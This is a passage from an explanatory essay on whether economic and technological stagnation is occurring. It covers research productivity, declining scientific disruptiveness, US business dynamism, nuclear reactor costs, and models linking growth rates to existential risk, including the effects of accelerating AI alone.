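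Another explanation is that extra research has little effect on total factor productivity. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of statistical methods, points out that the calculation assumes λ is well above zero, meaning that more research effort produces noticeably more technology. If λ were close to zero, the pace of technological progress would hardly depend on research effort, and measured research productivity would fall simply because governments and companies were spending more. According to the survey, nothing in the paper or its data rules this out, so anyone who relies on Jones's breakdown of American growth needs another reason to believe that research drives total factor productivity.

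If λ really were close to zero, losing researchers to population decline would hardly slow innovation, but adding millions of AI researchers would hardly speed it up either.

### New fields

Every technology eventually becomes harder to improve. A study of calculating machines would have covered mechanical gears in 1900 and relays or vacuum tubes in 1940. Either study could have found diminishing returns just before a new technology made the old one obsolete. Guzey and colleagues quote an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen in which Bloom agrees that progress in any single area, from the wheel to corn yields, slows down. Bloom says the question is whether enough new fields appear to make up for it.

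Whole-economy figures can show roughly whether new fields keep the returns to research from falling, since they include the benefits of every new field that raised measured output. Figures for individual fields cannot show this, because they follow fields that already exist. The whole-economy figures suggest that returns fell despite electronics, antibiotics and the internet, though these may have slowed the fall. The next new field could still be more productive than any of those.

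*Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*, a post on a forum about progress, accepts that ideas get harder to find but notes that people also get better at finding them, through better tools and larger budgets. Growth has accelerated over the very long run, so the second effect has usually been stronger, and on this view the slowdown of the last fifty years is the exception. But the population was also growing for most of that history, so the long record is less reassuring about a century in which the number of possible researchers may fall.

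### Whether papers and patents are less disruptive

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk (2023) looked for signs of declining originality in citations. In an article for *Nature*, they analysed about 45 million scientific papers and 3.9 million patents using the CD index, which compares how often later work cites a paper with how often it cites the older research that the paper built on. If biologists cite a new paper and stop citing its predecessors, the paper has probably changed the direction of the field. If they keep citing both, it has added to existing work.

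To calculate the index for a paper, take all the papers that appeared in the following five years and count three groups:

- F papers cite the new paper but none of its references.
- B papers cite the new paper and at least one of its references.
- R papers cite at least one of its references but not the new paper.

The index is

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R).

If F is 6, B is 2 and R is 12, the index is 4/20, or 0.2. The index ranges from −1 to 1. The average index for papers fell by 92% to 100% between 1945 and 2010, depending on the field. The average for patents fell by 79% to 92% between 1980 and 2010.

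When a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, so the index is F/F and a single citation gives the paper the highest possible score of 1. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that a bug in the plotting software had dropped 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of 1 from the original study's charts but not from its averages. When they removed these papers and patents, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

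A small number of such entries can have a large effect. Suppose papers typically score 0.02, but 10% of old papers and 2% of new ones score 1 because their references are missing. The average falls by two thirds, from 0.118 to about 0.04, although science has not changed. Holst and colleagues looked up the original documents for random samples of 100 papers and 100 patents listed without references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents cited earlier work. They concluded that the curves mostly show databases improving.

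Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, reply that much of this problem comes from their critics' data. For papers, the critics relied heavily on the SciSciNet database, which lists about three times as many entries without references as Web of Science, the source used in the original study. SciSciNet includes millions of editorials, obituaries and letters, as well as 456 *For Dummies* guides, few of which would be expected to cite anything. Of the 100 papers the critics checked, 48 were also in Web of Science, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded there.

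They then took the critics' own data and removed every paper without references. Average disruptiveness still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. For comparison, the shift towards citing older papers was 13.2 points and the growth in the size of research teams was 28 points. In Web of Science data, a regression that controls separately for papers without references gives a fall of 0.082 in the disruptiveness index, close to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

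With more than 20 million papers, almost any change is statistically significant, so the size of the change matters more. The reply makes a good case that disruptiveness has fallen, but it does not restore the original estimate of a decline of more than 90%. Park and colleagues also cite studies that found rising disruptiveness in young or fast-moving fields such as AI and fetal surgery, which fits the idea that new fields can renew progress.

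Even a large fall in disruptiveness would be only indirect evidence about economic growth. A paper that shows how to make solar cells 5% cheaper may score low because it builds closely on earlier work, yet matter more to the economy than one that overturns a theory. The 2023 study also found that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed fairly steady. A steady number of breakthroughs from a growing number of researchers means that research productivity has fallen without progress slowing.

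### Less productive research and slower progress

If research productivity falls by 5% a year and research effort rises by 5% a year, growth does not change. Chips followed this pattern for four decades. In *Big ideas are getting harder to find*, Bloom likewise describes the economy as more or less compensating for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The evidence so far is broadly consistent with fairly steady growth sustained by more and more research, which can continue only while the number of researchers, or what each can do, keeps rising.

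Research productivity won't necessarily keep falling by 5% a year, though. In Jones's model, ideas get harder to find as technology advances, rather than with time, so when progress slows, ideas also get harder more slowly. This is why a stable population in his model never reaches a technological ceiling. If productivity instead kept falling by 5.1% a year after research effort stopped rising, technology that was growing by 1% a year would never get more than about 22% above today's level.

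American total factor productivity has grown in close to a straight line since 1950, according to Guzey and colleagues. It rose by 33% between 1970 and 2019. Spread evenly over those years, that rise implies a growth rate of about 0.7% in 1970 and 0.5% in 2019. If productivity keeps adding the same amount each year, the rate will fall to about 0.4% in 2068, which would be a disappointing slowdown but not stagnation.

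American output per hour was still growing in 2025. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that it grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, but it was only 1.9% higher than a year earlier, slightly below the average annual growth of about 2.1% since 1947. Quarterly figures are volatile, and output per hour also rises when companies buy more machines, as they have recently done in building data centres for AI. A few good quarters cannot show that research has become more productive, just as the bad decade after 1973 did not show that technology had gone backwards.

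### From ideas to growth

The magazine Asterisk suggests that ideas may be harder to sell, not harder to find. The best evidence for a similar claim comes from Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026). *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* tracks the patents of all American firms over 45 years and separates how research spending leads to patents from how patents lead to growth.

The number of patents per unit of research spending rose, and extra spending produced at least as many additional patents as before. Firms whose patenting grew faster also had faster growth in output per worker, and this relationship stayed fairly steady. But the average growth of firms, after allowing for their patents, declined. On this account, companies are still inventing and their inventions still help them, but something else is holding growth back.

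Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas because companies sometimes take them out to block competitors, and changes in the law can encourage patenting without increasing invention. The first version of the study, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025), partly addresses this by looking at high-quality patents, and it also found little sign of a general decline among them. But an invention can help one firm at the expense of its rivals, so even if inventions benefit their inventors as much as before, they may benefit the economy less.

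The two studies can both be right about their own data. Research can produce more patents per dollar while each percentage point of national growth requires more research, if other forces are slowing the economy. That would change what a government should do. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* notes that if low returns per researcher are the main constraint, adding researchers, human or artificial, is the obvious remedy. But if the constraint is how companies grow, compete and adopt new methods, many of the additional ideas could go unused.

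## Whether business dynamism and institutions are declining

Fort and colleagues found that American companies invent as much as ever but grow less from it, which may mean the economy is getting worse at putting ideas to use. In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), the economist Mancur Olson offered a general reason why this might happen to rich, peaceful countries. American statistics since about 1980 show fewer new firms and less movement of jobs between firms, but Olson's theory probably doesn't explain these declines.

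### Olson's theory

Everyone benefits from economic growth, including people who did nothing to produce it, so few people will pay to campaign for it. Suppose the members of a trade association earn 1% of the national income. If they lobby for a reform that makes the country $1 billion richer, they pay the whole cost of the campaign and receive about $10 million of the gain. If they lobby instead for a tariff that transfers $1 billion to them, they keep all of it and bear only 1% of the damage to the economy, so they gain from the tariff until the total damage reaches $100 billion. A group whose members earned half the national income would gain only until the damage reached $2 billion, so Olson worried much less about very broad organisations.

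Such groups take time to form. Small ones form sooner because members can see who is not contributing, while large ones need social pressure or inducements such as cheap insurance. The longer a country goes without war or revolution, the more groups it accumulates, and they protect existing jobs and methods against new ones. Olson therefore predicted that growth would slow in societies that had long been stable. It would be fastest where an upheaval had recently destroyed the groups, provided that stability followed.

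Mancur Olson's main example was Britain, which had escaped invasion and revolution for longer than any other major nation and grew more slowly than its rivals in the twentieth century. *how rich countries die* (Greenspun 2009) quotes his description of British factories where several unions each had a monopoly over a different craft. Germany and Japan, whose old interest groups had not survived dictatorship and defeat, grew very fast after 1945. But they also had to rebuild bombed cities and could copy American technology, so they would probably have grown fast anyway.

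For his statistical evidence, Olson compared American states and found that older states had more union members and slower growth. Oates and Wallis, in *Does Economic Sclerosis Set in With Age?*, repeated the analysis with data for the whole twentieth century. They found no convincing evidence that older states grew more slowly. They also found that younger states typically had relatively large governments.

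Cross-country tests have also given mixed results. Coates and Heckelman (2003), in *Interest Groups and Investment*, used data on 42 countries and found support for the idea that interest groups reduce investment in the rich countries of the OECD, but a different effect elsewhere. Unger and Van Waarden (1999), in *Interest Associations and Economic Growth*, presented evidence that such groups can help an economy. Heckelman (2007), in *Explaining the Rain*, reviewed more than 50 studies and concluded that they generally support Olson, though by no means all do. Hager (2020), in *Special Interest Groups and Growth*, pooled the statistical results and suggested that the theory may be too complex to test with such methods.

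Even the favourable studies are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Heckelman points out that only a handful directly checked whether stable societies accumulate interest groups. Many others only compared stability with growth, and a country's growth can slow after decades of peace for other reasons, such as having caught up with the technological leaders.

### Fewer new firms, fewer jobs moving

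Olson's theory implies that a long-stable country will become slower to shift workers and money to new uses. Researchers can measure this in the United States with Census Bureau records of every private employer outside farming. *The Role of Entrepreneurship in US Job Creation and Economic Dynamism* (Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2014) compared the late 1980s with the years just before the 2007–09 recession, so that both periods had fairly strong growth.

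| Measure | Late 1980s | Just before the 2007–09 recession |
|---|---|---|
| New firms, as a share of all firms | 12.0% | 10.6% |
| Jobs created each year, as a share of employment | 18.9% | 15.8% |
| Jobs destroyed each year, as a share of employment | 16.1% | 13.4% |
| Young firms' share of all firms | 47% | 39% |
| Young firms' share of employment | 18.9% | 13.4% |

The share of employment at young firms, those about five years old or less, has fallen to about 10%, according to Brookings' *Declining business dynamism*.

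The number of new American firms has changed much less than their share of all firms. There were 564,000 startups in 1977 and 557,000 in 2006, according to the Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the American central bank. They made up 16.5% of firms in 1977 but 10.8% in 2006, because the total number of firms had grown by about half.

Some of the decline was probably healthy. In retail, national chains replaced independent shops, and the share of activity at single-location firms fell from 70% in 1948 to 39% in 1997. New chain stores were usually more productive than the shops they replaced, so retail became more efficient while fewer people started firms. In high technology, however, jobs moved between employers at a rising rate until 2000 and at a much lower rate afterwards, according to NBER's *Synthesizing Micro and Macro Evidence on the US Economy*. That drop is harder to attribute to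 more productive chains.

Job creation and destruction together fell from 35.0% of employment to 29.2%, or by about a sixth. In manufacturing, around 40% of productivity growth comes from better factories opening and expanding while worse ones shrink and close. If that part also fell by a sixth, productivity growth of 2% a year would drop to just under 1.9%, by this rough calculation. The true loss could be larger, because young firms do more research relative to their sales, and because the job shifts that no longer happen might have been the most useful ones. Still, only a much bigger decline in dynamism would bring growth close to zero.

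### Why dynamism fell

Slower growth of the labour force is the simplest explanation. If the average firm stays the same size, the number of firms grows as fast as the number of workers, so

entry rate = exit rate + growth rate of the labour force.

The American labour force grew by more than 2.5% a year in the 1970s and by well under 1% in the 2010s. That slowdown alone would lower the entry rate by about two percentage points. The exit rate then falls too, because young firms are the most likely to fail and there are fewer of them. Hugo Hopenhayn, Julian Neira and Rish Singhania (2022) modelled this mechanism and found that slower population growth could explain the decline in entry and much of the shift of workers into large firms.

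Decker and colleagues calculated that the ageing of American firms accounts for only about a quarter of the fall in job creation and destruction. Most of the fall happened within groups of firms of the same age. In a later paper (2020), the same four economists found that a firm that becomes more productive than its competitors now hires fewer extra workers than it would have in the 1980s.

Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates (2021, 2023) trace the decline in business dynamism to a slower spread of knowledge from leading firms to the rest. If followers find it harder to copy the leader, they fall further behind and compete less, and fewer people try to start new firms. The leader then has less reason to keep improving. Akcigit and Ates also use their model to consider lower corporate taxes, larger research subsidies and higher entry costs, but a slower spread of knowledge reproduces the recent trends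 best. It would also explain how patents could keep helping the firms that own them while the economy as a whole gained less. But nobody can observe the spread of knowledge directly, so this conclusion depends heavily on the model.

Others blame market concentration. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger (2020) estimated that the average American firm charged 21% above marginal cost in 1980 and 61% above in 2016. Economists dispute the size of this rise, and weak entry may have caused part of it, since established firms can charge more when they face fewer new competitors.

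The Roosevelt Institute's *Declining Entrepreneurship, Labor Mobility, and Business Dynamism* (2016) attributes the decline mainly to weak demand for workers. People hesitate to leave a stable job for a new company when they may not find another stable job if the company fails. Part of the evidence is that hiring and quitting rose in the 1990s boom and declined from 2000.

Regulation is the explanation closest to Olson's theory, but it has little empirical support. Nathan Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok (2018) compared industries by how much federal regulation applied to them and found no sign that the heavily regulated ones had lost more dynamism. Their measure leaves out state and local rules, such as occupational licensing and zoning, which may matter more to someone opening a small business.

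### The boom since 2020

Americans unexpectedly began filing many more applications to start businesses in the summer of 2020, and the boom has lasted. They filed 534,947 in September 2026 (Census Bureau, *Business Formation Statistics*, 2026), compared with a monthly average of 271,616 in the five years before the pandemic (ADP Research, *Small business startups*, 2025).

Most of these businesses will never employ anyone. The Census Bureau expects 29,022 of the September applications, or about one in 18, to produce a firm with employees within a year. *What does the pandemic surge in (U.S.) startups mean?* (Decker, 2025) shows that the bureau's forecasts have been too high for retail, probably because many online sellers apply but never hire. The Census Bureau (2026) has since removed internet sellers from its count of the applications most likely to lead to jobs.

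The boom in new firms with employees is smaller but real. Decker and Haltiwanger (2024), in *Surging Business Formation in the Pandemic*, used ownership records to rule out old companies registering under new tax numbers. They found that more new firms with employees appeared in the year to March 2022 than in any year since before the 2007–09 recession. By Decker's count, new firms added about 1.9 million jobs a year from 2022 to 2024, the most since 2007.

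The startup rate rose to 8.9% in 2021, as Newman and Fikri report, but was still below the 12.0% of the late 1980s. The Chicago Fed's *Small Business Employment in the Pandemic Era and Beyond* (2025) shows that the share of workers at firms with fewer than 50 employees is still shrinking. The Kauffman Foundation's *2025 Early Stage Entrepreneurship National Report* (2026) puts the share of adults who became entrepreneurs in an average month of 2025 at 0.36%, above the pre-pandemic level. But job creation by startups has stagnated well below the rates of the late 1990s, according to Startland News' *Good data can light the path* (2026).

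The boom does show that the decline could be reversed. It also helps in judging the explanations for the decline, since American interest groups were still there in 2020 and labour force growth did not return to its 1970s pace. Government stimulus was very large, however, and Decker found that the number of new firms rose most in industries that had responded strongly to stimulus before. Counties with the biggest rise in applications also had the biggest rise in people quitting their jobs. Both findings fit the Roosevelt Institute's account. The amount of federal regulation in an industry again made no clear difference.

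### Building a nuclear reactor

Rules may do more harm to construction than to new firms. Thiel complained in his interview with The Harvard Salient that a nuclear reactor can take 15 years to build instead of two, and that the United States has approved basically no reactor designs in almost 50 years. But regulators have certified several, including the AP1000, which was used for the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

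Vogtle is a good test of how much regulation explains. Its owners applied for a licence in March 2008 and received it in February 2012. They expected to finish by 2017 for about $14 billion. The first of the two reactors entered service in July 2023 and the second in April 2024, at a total cost of about $35 billion, or roughly $16,000 per kilowatt of capacity.

The project took a little over 15 years from application to first operation, as Thiel says, but licensing took only four of them. Most of the delay came afterwards, when suppliers delivered faulty parts, workers had to redo jobs because engineers had not finished the detailed design, and Westinghouse, which was responsible for building the reactors, went bankrupt in 2017. Regulation also contributed to this later delay, because a rule about aircraft crashes forced Westinghouse to redesign the outer building, and inspectors had to approve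 many later changes.

Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) studied five decades of American reactor costs and found that more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, which keeps radioactive material inside after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules caused only part of that increase. They also found that reactor builders' costs did not fall with practice, unlike those of most manufacturers.

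Comparisons between countries also support this. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016) found that costs rose much more slowly in many other countries than in the United States, and fell in some, including South Korea. A Korean company later built four reactors in the United Arab Emirates in eight to nine years each, at perhaps a third of Vogtle's cost per kilowatt. But China's first AP1000 took more than nine years, only about a year less than Vogtle's. The gap was much wider for the EPR, a French-designed reactor. China's first took nine years and Finland's took almost eighteen.

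China and South Korea have less demanding politics around nuclear power, but they also had experienced workers and suppliers because they kept building reactors. Finland and the United States had built none for decades. There are too few reactors to separate the two causes, and they interact, since strict rules reduce orders, which leaves builders inexperienced. There is similar reason to doubt that rules alone explain high railway costs. Researchers at New York University found that a recent subway extension in New York cost 8 to 12 times as much as comparable lines abroad, many of them in European countries with strict environmental and labour laws.

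### Did progress stall around 1970?

Thiel's broader claim, that progress outside computing largely stopped around 1970, relies on examples like these. One of his measures is the speed of travel, which peaked with the supersonic airliner Concorde, retired in 2003. But the number of airline passengers rose from about 300 million in 1970 to more than 4 billion in 2019 because flying became much cheaper. Travel speed doesn't measure this growth or the fall of more than 99% in the price of solar panels since the 1970s.

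*Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel’s Myth of Stagnation*, a reply to Thiel's interview with Douthat, raises two further objections. The first is that digital technology changes physical industries such as farming, freight and drug discovery, so it makes little sense to count it separately from "real" progress. The second is that most breakthroughs combine existing technologies, as the smartphone combined the telephone, the microprocessor and satellite navigation, so a period of small improvements may make a later breakthrough possible. The second objection would be hard to disprove, because any slow period could still lead to a breakthrough. The reply agrees with Thiel about institutions and cites the American failure to build high-speed rail as an example.

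Estimates of American productivity growth show a slowdown after 1970, but from an unusually high rate. Robert Gordon, an economist who is pessimistic about growth, estimated that total factor productivity grew by about 0.5% a year from 1890 to 1920, 1.9% from 1920 to 1970, and 0.6% from 1970 to 2014. The middle period included the spread of electricity, cars and antibiotics. Growth after 1970 was about as fast as it was from 1890 to 1920, when Edison and the Wright brothers were working.

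For the world as a whole, 1970 is an even less convincing turning point. Average income per person has roughly doubled since then, and life expectancy has risen from about 56 years to 73. The world can therefore keep getting much richer for half a century after its leading economy slows down. Much of this improvement came from poorer countries adopting existing technology, so it doesn't prove that inventors are as productive as before.

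### One country, and partly one cause

The decline in American dynamism is well documented, but it is partly linked to the fall in birth rates. Fewer births lead to a smaller labour force about twenty years later, and so to fewer new firms. James Liang, Hui Wang and Edward Lazear (2018) found that countries with older populations have markedly fewer entrepreneurs, and suggested that young people have less chance to learn how to run a business when older people fill the senior jobs. Treating low fertility and low firm entry as independent signs of stagnation therefore partly counts the same trend twice. This link also means that firm entry will probably keep falling. With an exit rate of 8% and a labour force shrinking by 1% a year, only 7% of firms would be new.

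Lindsey, a writer at the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, thinks cultural and institutional obstacles make progress slower and messier without stopping it. The evidence on firms supports him, since even a large fall in dynamism reduces growth only slightly. He thinks the most plausible hard limit on progress is diminishing returns to research combined with a population that stops growing and may shrink.

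Most of the detailed evidence also comes from the United States. Flavio Calvino, Chiara Criscuolo and Rudy Verlhac (2020) found that firm entry and job reallocation had declined on average across 18 countries, which makes a purely American cause less likely. But these were mostly rich countries with ageing populations. After 2020, business applications or registrations rose strongly in the United States, Australia and France, but not in most of the countries Decker compared. China, meanwhile, has built more than 40,000 kilometres of high-speed railway since 2008.

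Olson's theory gives little reason to expect every country to stagnate at the same time. He argued that interest groups accumulate in a country after a great upheaval, and countries had their last upheavals decades or centuries apart. If he was right, some countries should be growing quickly while others slow down, and the slower ones can copy the others' inventions.

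## Whether stagnation makes catastrophe more likely

A stagnant world would still have nuclear weapons and the knowledge of how to engineer viruses. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* gives the most careful argument that stagnating with such technology is dangerous. The argument is fairly strong against permanent stagnation, but it gives much less support to hastening AI because it is about speeding up all technology together.

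### Crossing a dangerous stretch at two speeds

Trammell and Aschenbrenner start with the case where the hazard rate δ depends only on the level of technology A. The chance of surviving in the long run is exp(−∫δ dt), so what matters is the total hazard that people live through. If technology keeps advancing, that total can also be added up level by level:

∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

The hazard from each level of technology is proportional to the time the world spends at that level. A world that advances twice as fast spends half as long at every level, so it faces half the total hazard.

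Suppose the world must pass through four more levels of technology before the danger becomes negligible. It spends 50 years at each level if progress is slow and 25 if progress is fast.

| Level | Hazard rate per year | Hazard added, slow world | Hazard added, fast world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| 2 | 0.20% | 10% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 0.02% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Total | | 18.5% | 9.25% |
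| Chance of survival | | 83% | 91% |

The fast world looks riskier for the first 50 years, when its cumulative hazard reaches 6.25%, compared with 2.5% in the slow world. By year 100, the fast world has crossed all the levels, while the slow world has accumulated 12.5% and still has two levels to cross.

If people stay at level 2, they face a 0.2% risk of catastrophe every year. Their chance of surviving is about 37% after 500 years and 2% after 2,000, and it keeps falling towards zero. Going back to a safer time would not help for long either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924, when the hazard rate was perhaps much lower. People would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs and biological hazards of the past century again, and with enough repeats, one would presumably end in catastrophe.

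This argument assumes that the danger eventually fades. If the hazard rate instead settled at 0.2% a year forever, hurrying could bring catastrophe closer. A world that stopped at level 1 would last 2,000 years on average, while one that hurried on to the permanent 0.2% rate would last only about 500 years after reaching it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that faster growth can shorten civilisation's life expectancy in such cases, so their argument against stagnation depends on there being some reason to expect the danger to fade.

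### Why richer people might make the world safer

Their reason is the one Aschenbrenner gave in 2020, that people buy more safety as they get richer. In the simulation in the 2024 paper, the hazard rate is

δ = 0.00012 × A × x²

Here A is the most people could consume, and x is the share of A they do consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by spending it on things like pandemic detection or by banning profitable but risky technologies. If they give up nothing, doubling A doubles the hazard rate. But if they keep consumption constant while A doubles, x halves and so does the hazard rate.

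How much they choose to give up depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a parameter γ. Doubling someone's consumption divides the value of her next dollar by 2^γ, so the next dollar is worth half as much when γ is 1 and about a third as much when γ is 1.5, the figure used in the simulation. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. At exactly 1, the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow because the sum of 1/t over all future years is infinite. Macroeconomic estimates of γ are usually above 1, so the result is plausible, but it would not hold if those estimates were somewhat too high.

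Trammell and Aschenbrenner set today's hazard rate at about 0.1% a year to match the Stern Review. The rate then rises for about 25 years before falling, and the chance of long-run survival is about 65%. A sudden ten-year advance in all technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, and a ten-year halt would lower it by about the same amount. A halt of two centuries would lower it to about 53%. On these numbers, a halt would have to last for generations to substantially curtail humanity's future. In an early draft, Aschenbrenner had warned that even short-term stagnation could do so.

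Very slow growth has the same long-run problem as no growth. If technology grows in proportion to t^k, the simulation's parameters allow long-run survival only when k is above 5. In Jones's model of innovation, technology grows as the cube root of time when the number of researchers is constant, so k is only a third. The two models together imply that even a stable population would eventually suffer a catastrophe, because its incomes would rise too slowly to pay for enough safety.

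The safe path also requires people to give up a lot of consumption. Once the hazard rate starts to fall in the simulation, x, the share of potential consumption that people keep, shrinks by at least 1.2% a year, so within 60 years they would be giving up half of what they could consume. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, or roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the true sacrifice, since it leaves out spending that also serves other purposes and the cost of regulation. A figure a thousand times larger would still be 0.1% of output.

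### Thorstad's doubts about a time of perils

Thorstad, who criticised longtermist calculations for ignoring background risk, also doubts that the present danger is temporary. His paper *High Risk, Low Reward* takes the time of perils to mean less than 50 centuries of elevated risk, followed by a risk below 1% per century. Harris (2023), in *Summary*, reports that Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's argument the best one for this hypothesis, but has three objections to it:

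1. It treats consumption as the source of danger, although the worst risks plausibly come from technology. The danger of bioterrorism, for example, grows with people's ability to make and distribute biological materials.
2. It assumes that more work on safety will reduce the risk enough. That is unclear even for asteroids, because the technology to deflect one away from Earth could also direct one towards it.
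3. Real governments may not behave as well as the planner in the model.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that Thorstad was criticising an earlier draft, and that they believe their current model withstands the criticism. The model largely meets the first objection, because better technology now raises the hazard rate directly unless people pay to reduce it. But it meets the second only by assuming, in its formula, that a richer world can make itself safer without consuming less. They argue that if this were false, catastrophe would be unavoidable at any speed unless consumption fell to zero. This is a reason to hope the assumption is true, but not evidence for it.

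They concede much of the third objection, since they assume that policy is optimal but cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that actual spending on existential risk is far from optimal. One commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the early draft, points out that governments, however rich, build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest. The United States was already the world's richest large country when it built the hydrogen bomb.

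Thorstad mentions AI only in a footnote of his paper. In the comments on Harris's summary, Larks objects that AI is the main reason most people believe in a time of perils, since they expect a well-behaved superintelligence to remove the other dangers. Wei Dai asks what could plausibly keep the risk at 10% per century forever, when a technologically mature civilisation could build defences against every known threat. Others answer that nobody has shown that AI would reduce all risks to almost zero.

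If Larks is right, the gradual growth of safety spending matters much less, because the danger would end when somebody built safe superintelligent AI rather than when people became rich enough. This is a more direct reason to want AI, but it makes humanity's prospects depend on how the AI is built.

### Speeding up only AI

The finding that acceleration reduces risk applies when everything that affects the hazard rate speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which this condition fails. The hazard rate is A × x, where x now stands for laws and safety tools that improve at a pace unaffected by the rest of technology, with x = (1 + t)^−2.

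If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the total hazard over all time is 2, and the chance of survival is e^−2, or about 14%. If people speed up A so that it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, and safety tools improve only as fast as before, the total hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

Hastening AI alone could have this effect. A government can subsidise data centres and relax limits on training without speeding up treaties, courts or safety research. Most advocates of delay propose the reverse, which is to slow AI while safety research continues at its usual pace. That could raise the chance of survival. Slowing everything together would not, because people would reach each level of AI later but no better prepared.

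The second difficulty is transition risk. If the yearly danger is proportional to the pace of research, changing the pace does not change the total danger, and only stopping before a dangerous experiment avoids its risk. But if experiments are more dangerous when run close together, going faster increases the total. For example, if doubling the pace quadruples the yearly danger, the total doubles even though the period is half as long. This could well be true of AI experiments, since companies in a hurry have less time to study one system before training the next.

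Safety spending could counteract this. When experiments come faster, the danger each year is greater, so people have more reason to pay for protection. Some kinds of protection cover many experiments at once. Monitoring sewage for new viruses, for example, can catch an outbreak from any laboratory, whereas every laboratory needs its own safety cabinets. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that this extra spending can make acceleration safer, but only after people have started to make sacrifices for safety, which is still about 25 years away in their main simulation.

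Their December 2025 version considers both kinds of risk together. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they say that the growth rate that minimises risk may be finite, but "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive." The abstract adds that this rate "may easily be high", though a positive rate can be slower than today's.

Suppose that developing the next set of technologies takes a century at today's pace, with a 2% risk of catastrophe from existing dangers and 8% from new inventions, and that the total risk from inventions is proportional to the pace. At half the pace, the risk from existing dangers doubles to 4% because development takes twice as long, while the risk from inventions falls to 4%, so the total falls from 10% to 8%. At double the pace, the total rises to 17%, and at a tenth of the pace it rises to almost 21%. Near-stagnation is the most dangerous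 of the four paces in this example, but halving today's pace would still reduce the risk.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) takes similar models as a reason to give safety more weight than faster growth, other things being equal, because the models predict that people will want more safety as they get richer. It proposes directing effort towards goals other than acceleration, without deliberately slowing science.

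### How dangerous the present level of technology is

How much stagnation adds to the risk of extinction depends on the hazard from existing technology, because natural hazards contribute very little. Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues (2019) estimated that the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is probably below 1 in 870,000. Our genus, *Homo*, has existed for about two million years. With a yearly risk of 1 in 870,000, it would have had only a 10% chance of lasting that long, and a higher risk would make its survival even less likely. If the yearly risk is below 1 in 870,000, the risk of natural extinction over two centuries is at most about 0.02%.

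Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are much more dangerous, but we have no long record from which to calculate their risk. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records on shorter-range questions) to estimate risks up to 2100. Ord gave his own estimates for the next century in *The Precipice* (2020). The last two columns of the table add the two risks together and spread them evenly over time, so they are only a rough guide.

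| Estimate | Nuclear war | Engineered pandemic | Together, per year | Over 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.07% | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.2% |
| Extinction, specialists | 0.55% | 1% | 0.02% | 4% |
| Existential catastrophe, Ord | 0.1% | 3.3% | 0.035% | 7% |
| Death of over 10% of humanity, superforecasters | 4% | 0.8% | 0.06% | 12% |
| Death of over 10% of humanity, specialists | 8% | 3% | 0.15% | 26% |

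All the estimates of extinction or existential catastrophe are well below the 0.1% a year in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation. At the specialists' 0.02% a year, a ten-year halt would add only about 0.2 percentage points of risk, but two centuries of stagnation would add several points on either their figures or Ord's. People who fear that civilisation might never recover from a great disaster have more reason to worry, because such disasters are much more likely than extinction.

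These figures also include dangers that forecasters expect from new technology, some of which would never appear in a stagnant world. But existing methods could still spread to more people, so the biological risk might keep rising for some time after research stopped.

AI could raise this background risk before lowering it. In another Forecasting Research Institute study, from 2025, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused pandemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. That rose to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems. The experts thought safeguards on AI models and checks on orders for synthetic DNA could bring the risk back to about 0.4%. Getting AI sooner would therefore raise this risk if the safeguards came later, as in the example of uneven acceleration.

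### Whether stagnation makes politics worse

Stagnation could also make people more willing to use the weapons they already have. In *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), the economist Benjamin Friedman argues that rising living standards make societies more tolerant, generous and democratic. People compare their lives with their own past and with their neighbours. When most of them are better off than they used to be, they worry less about falling behind others. When incomes stop rising, one group can gain only if another loses, so politics becomes a fight over how income is divided.

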